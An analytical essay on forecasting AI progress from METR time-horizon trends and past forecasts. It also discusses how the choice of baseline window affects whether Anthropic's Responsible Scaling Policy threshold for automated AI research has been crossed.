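As of summer 2025, METR's time horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024. AI could complete month-long tasks (167 working hours) by the end of 2029 if the seven-month trend continued, or by the end of 2027 if the four-month trend did. Requiring a stricter success rate of 80% delays the 2029 date by about a year but the 2027 date by only a few months, because each extra doubling takes longer on the slower trend.

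The seven-month trend, traced back from those dates, gives a time horizon of about four hours in November 2026, and the four-month trend gives about 18 hours. According to Faisal, the best models could by then finish tasks that take a person about a work week, so even the four-month trend gave too low an estimate, though METR had changed its tasks twice in between.

A fairer test starts with the estimates METR published in January 2026, after the first of those changes. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025 and uses each doubling time to project the horizon forward to 20 November 2026, the date of METR's update. The doubling time in the last row is based only on Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6.

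| Window | Doubling time | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 onward | 131 days | 36 hours |
| 2024 onward | 89 days | 89 hours |
| Two models, 73 days apart | 62 days | 302 hours |

If a work week is 40 hours, the window from 2023 onward came closest of the individual windows. The whole record gave about half the actual figure, the 2024 window more than twice, and the two-model window more than seven times. Averaging the slopes of the three long windows gives a doubling time of 125 days and a prediction of 39 hours. The close match must be partly luck, because "about a work week" is a rough figure and the starting value was uncertain. If the true time horizon was above 57 hours, the 2024 window predicted better than the 2023 one.

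### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2026, Cotra relied mostly on the long record to forecast how long a task AI agents would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. By March, after Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

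A time horizon of 40 hours in November was already at her 80th percentile. If it kept doubling every 110 days, as METR's latest figure suggests, it would reach 52 hours at the end of December. That is about twice her January median and half her March guess. She gave recent progress too little weight in January and seems to have given it too much in March.

In one case, a forecaster would have done better with a short window. METR's original report noted that time horizons might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024, but only six models supported this and it looked speculative. *METR Time Horizons*, a later review of the updated data, confirmed the change, finding a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025.

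For training compute, the short window did worse. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time, from five years of data, greatly overestimated the compute used for GPT-4.

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" forecast is often cited as an example of old trends producing too late a date. It estimated when companies could afford to train an AI system as capable as a human, using the human brain and other biological quantities as guides to the compute required. Its median date was in the 2050s. One key input was the growth of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra, and later Tom Davidson in a revised model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It actually grew 10.7-fold a year, so its slope on a log scale was 1.85 times what they expected.

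About three-quarters of that error came from algorithmic efficiency, which improved much faster than the 30% a year Cotra expected. The length of the window does not explain the gap, because efficiency had improved by about 68% a year in her seven-year record of image classifiers and by about 90% a year in the 21-year record of optimisation software. Cotra chose a lower figure than either because researchers had worked directly on those narrow benchmarks and she expected slower gains on a task that nobody could yet optimise for. Her adjustment accounts for nearly a third of the efficiency error. The rest arose because efficiency improved faster at the frontier than on the older tasks.

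Replacing the original inputs with the measured growth rates moved the median date in Davidson's model from 2043 to 2030.

Recent forecasts have moved just as sharply on much less data. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) after METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4%. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team working without AI.

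Their forecasts also depend on how much history they include. When they kept only the simulated histories that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because in many of the first set of histories AI's contribution grew faster than those two figures imply. A result that seemed so unlikely in August is evidence against the old model, but also a reason to doubt the imprecise measurement.

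These few cases favour neither the shortest nor the longest window. They also overlap, since several use the same measure and cover the same change in 2024. Recent data look better in a period when growth sped up, and the same forecasters would have done worse using recent data if growth had slowed.

### Anthropic's threshold

A safety rule can also depend on the window. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. Models would meet it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they caused a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

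The second route has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice "the fastest rate of extended progress" it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automated research is responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. By Anthropic's definition, progress has doubled when one year brings as much as two years would at the baseline rate. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

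Cotra paraphrases the baseline as the "fastest sustained rate". A footnote in the policy requires the baseline to cover at least three model generations but gives no length in months. Three generations could span less than five months if each numbered release counts (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview), or 27 months if only whole-number versions count (Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Fable 5).

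This choice matters because the fastest rate in a noisy record is usually partly luck. The table again uses a score that grows steadily by 15 points a year, with an error of 2 points per reading. It takes the rate in the fastest window in two years as the baseline and doubles that rate.

| Baseline window | Average fastest rate | Threshold at twice that rate | True speed-up needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
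| 2 months | 43 | 86 | 5.7-fold |
| 6 months | 21 | 42 | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 17 | 34 | 2.3-fold |
| 24 months | 15 | 30 | 2.0-fold |

With a two-month baseline, progress could quadruple without reaching the threshold. The opposite error occurs if the baseline comes from a long window and the current rate from a short one, because a two-month rate can easily exceed 30 points a year even when nothing has changed. Measuring both rates over windows of equal length avoids the second error and reduces the first, but doesn't eliminate it, because the fastest of many windows tends to show a higher rate than a single recent one.

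The baseline's dates also matter. According to Anthropic's notes on policy updates (2026), version 3.0, from February 2026, referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Doubling the public ECI's rate from before April 2024 gives a threshold of 16 points a year, which the industry had almost reached when reasoning models arrived. Doubling the later rate gives a threshold of 30. Using the fastest rate so far as the baseline therefore keeps an ordinary technical advance from counting as half of the required acceleration. But someone still has to decide when AI's own contribution to progress became significant, because faster progress after that date can't raise the baseline.

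### Has Anthropic crossed it?

Anthropic put the speed-up below twofold in its public risk report of August 2026 and judged the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July to be low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

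Anthropic's position had shifted by November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes new wording in the company's filing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said there that its internal estimates and expectations for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" the policy's definition. Four days later, after reading METR's assessment, Cotra wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed".

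The evidence supports either view, because METR's estimates of the slope ratio fall on both sides of two. METR also compared the latest year with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest extended rate. If progress over some stretch of three generations in that period was 10% faster than the average, METR's main estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.7. How much of the doubling AI caused matters less, because the policy requires AI to cause only a substantial part of it.

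No choice of window can fix another problem with a threshold of exactly two. If progress has exactly doubled, an unbiased estimate will fall below two about half the time, however much data it uses. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding safeguards.

Suppose an early warning goes off when the estimated slope ratio passes 1.5. If the old trend is known, a new model comes out every two months and each score has an error of 2 points, the warning would miss a true doubling 27% of the time after two months, 8% after four and 1% after six. If the pace hasn't changed, it would give false alarms at the same rates. These are best-case figures, since a single jump could also set off the warning. Waiting longer reduces these errors, but at a doubled pace AI advances as much in six months as it used to in a year.
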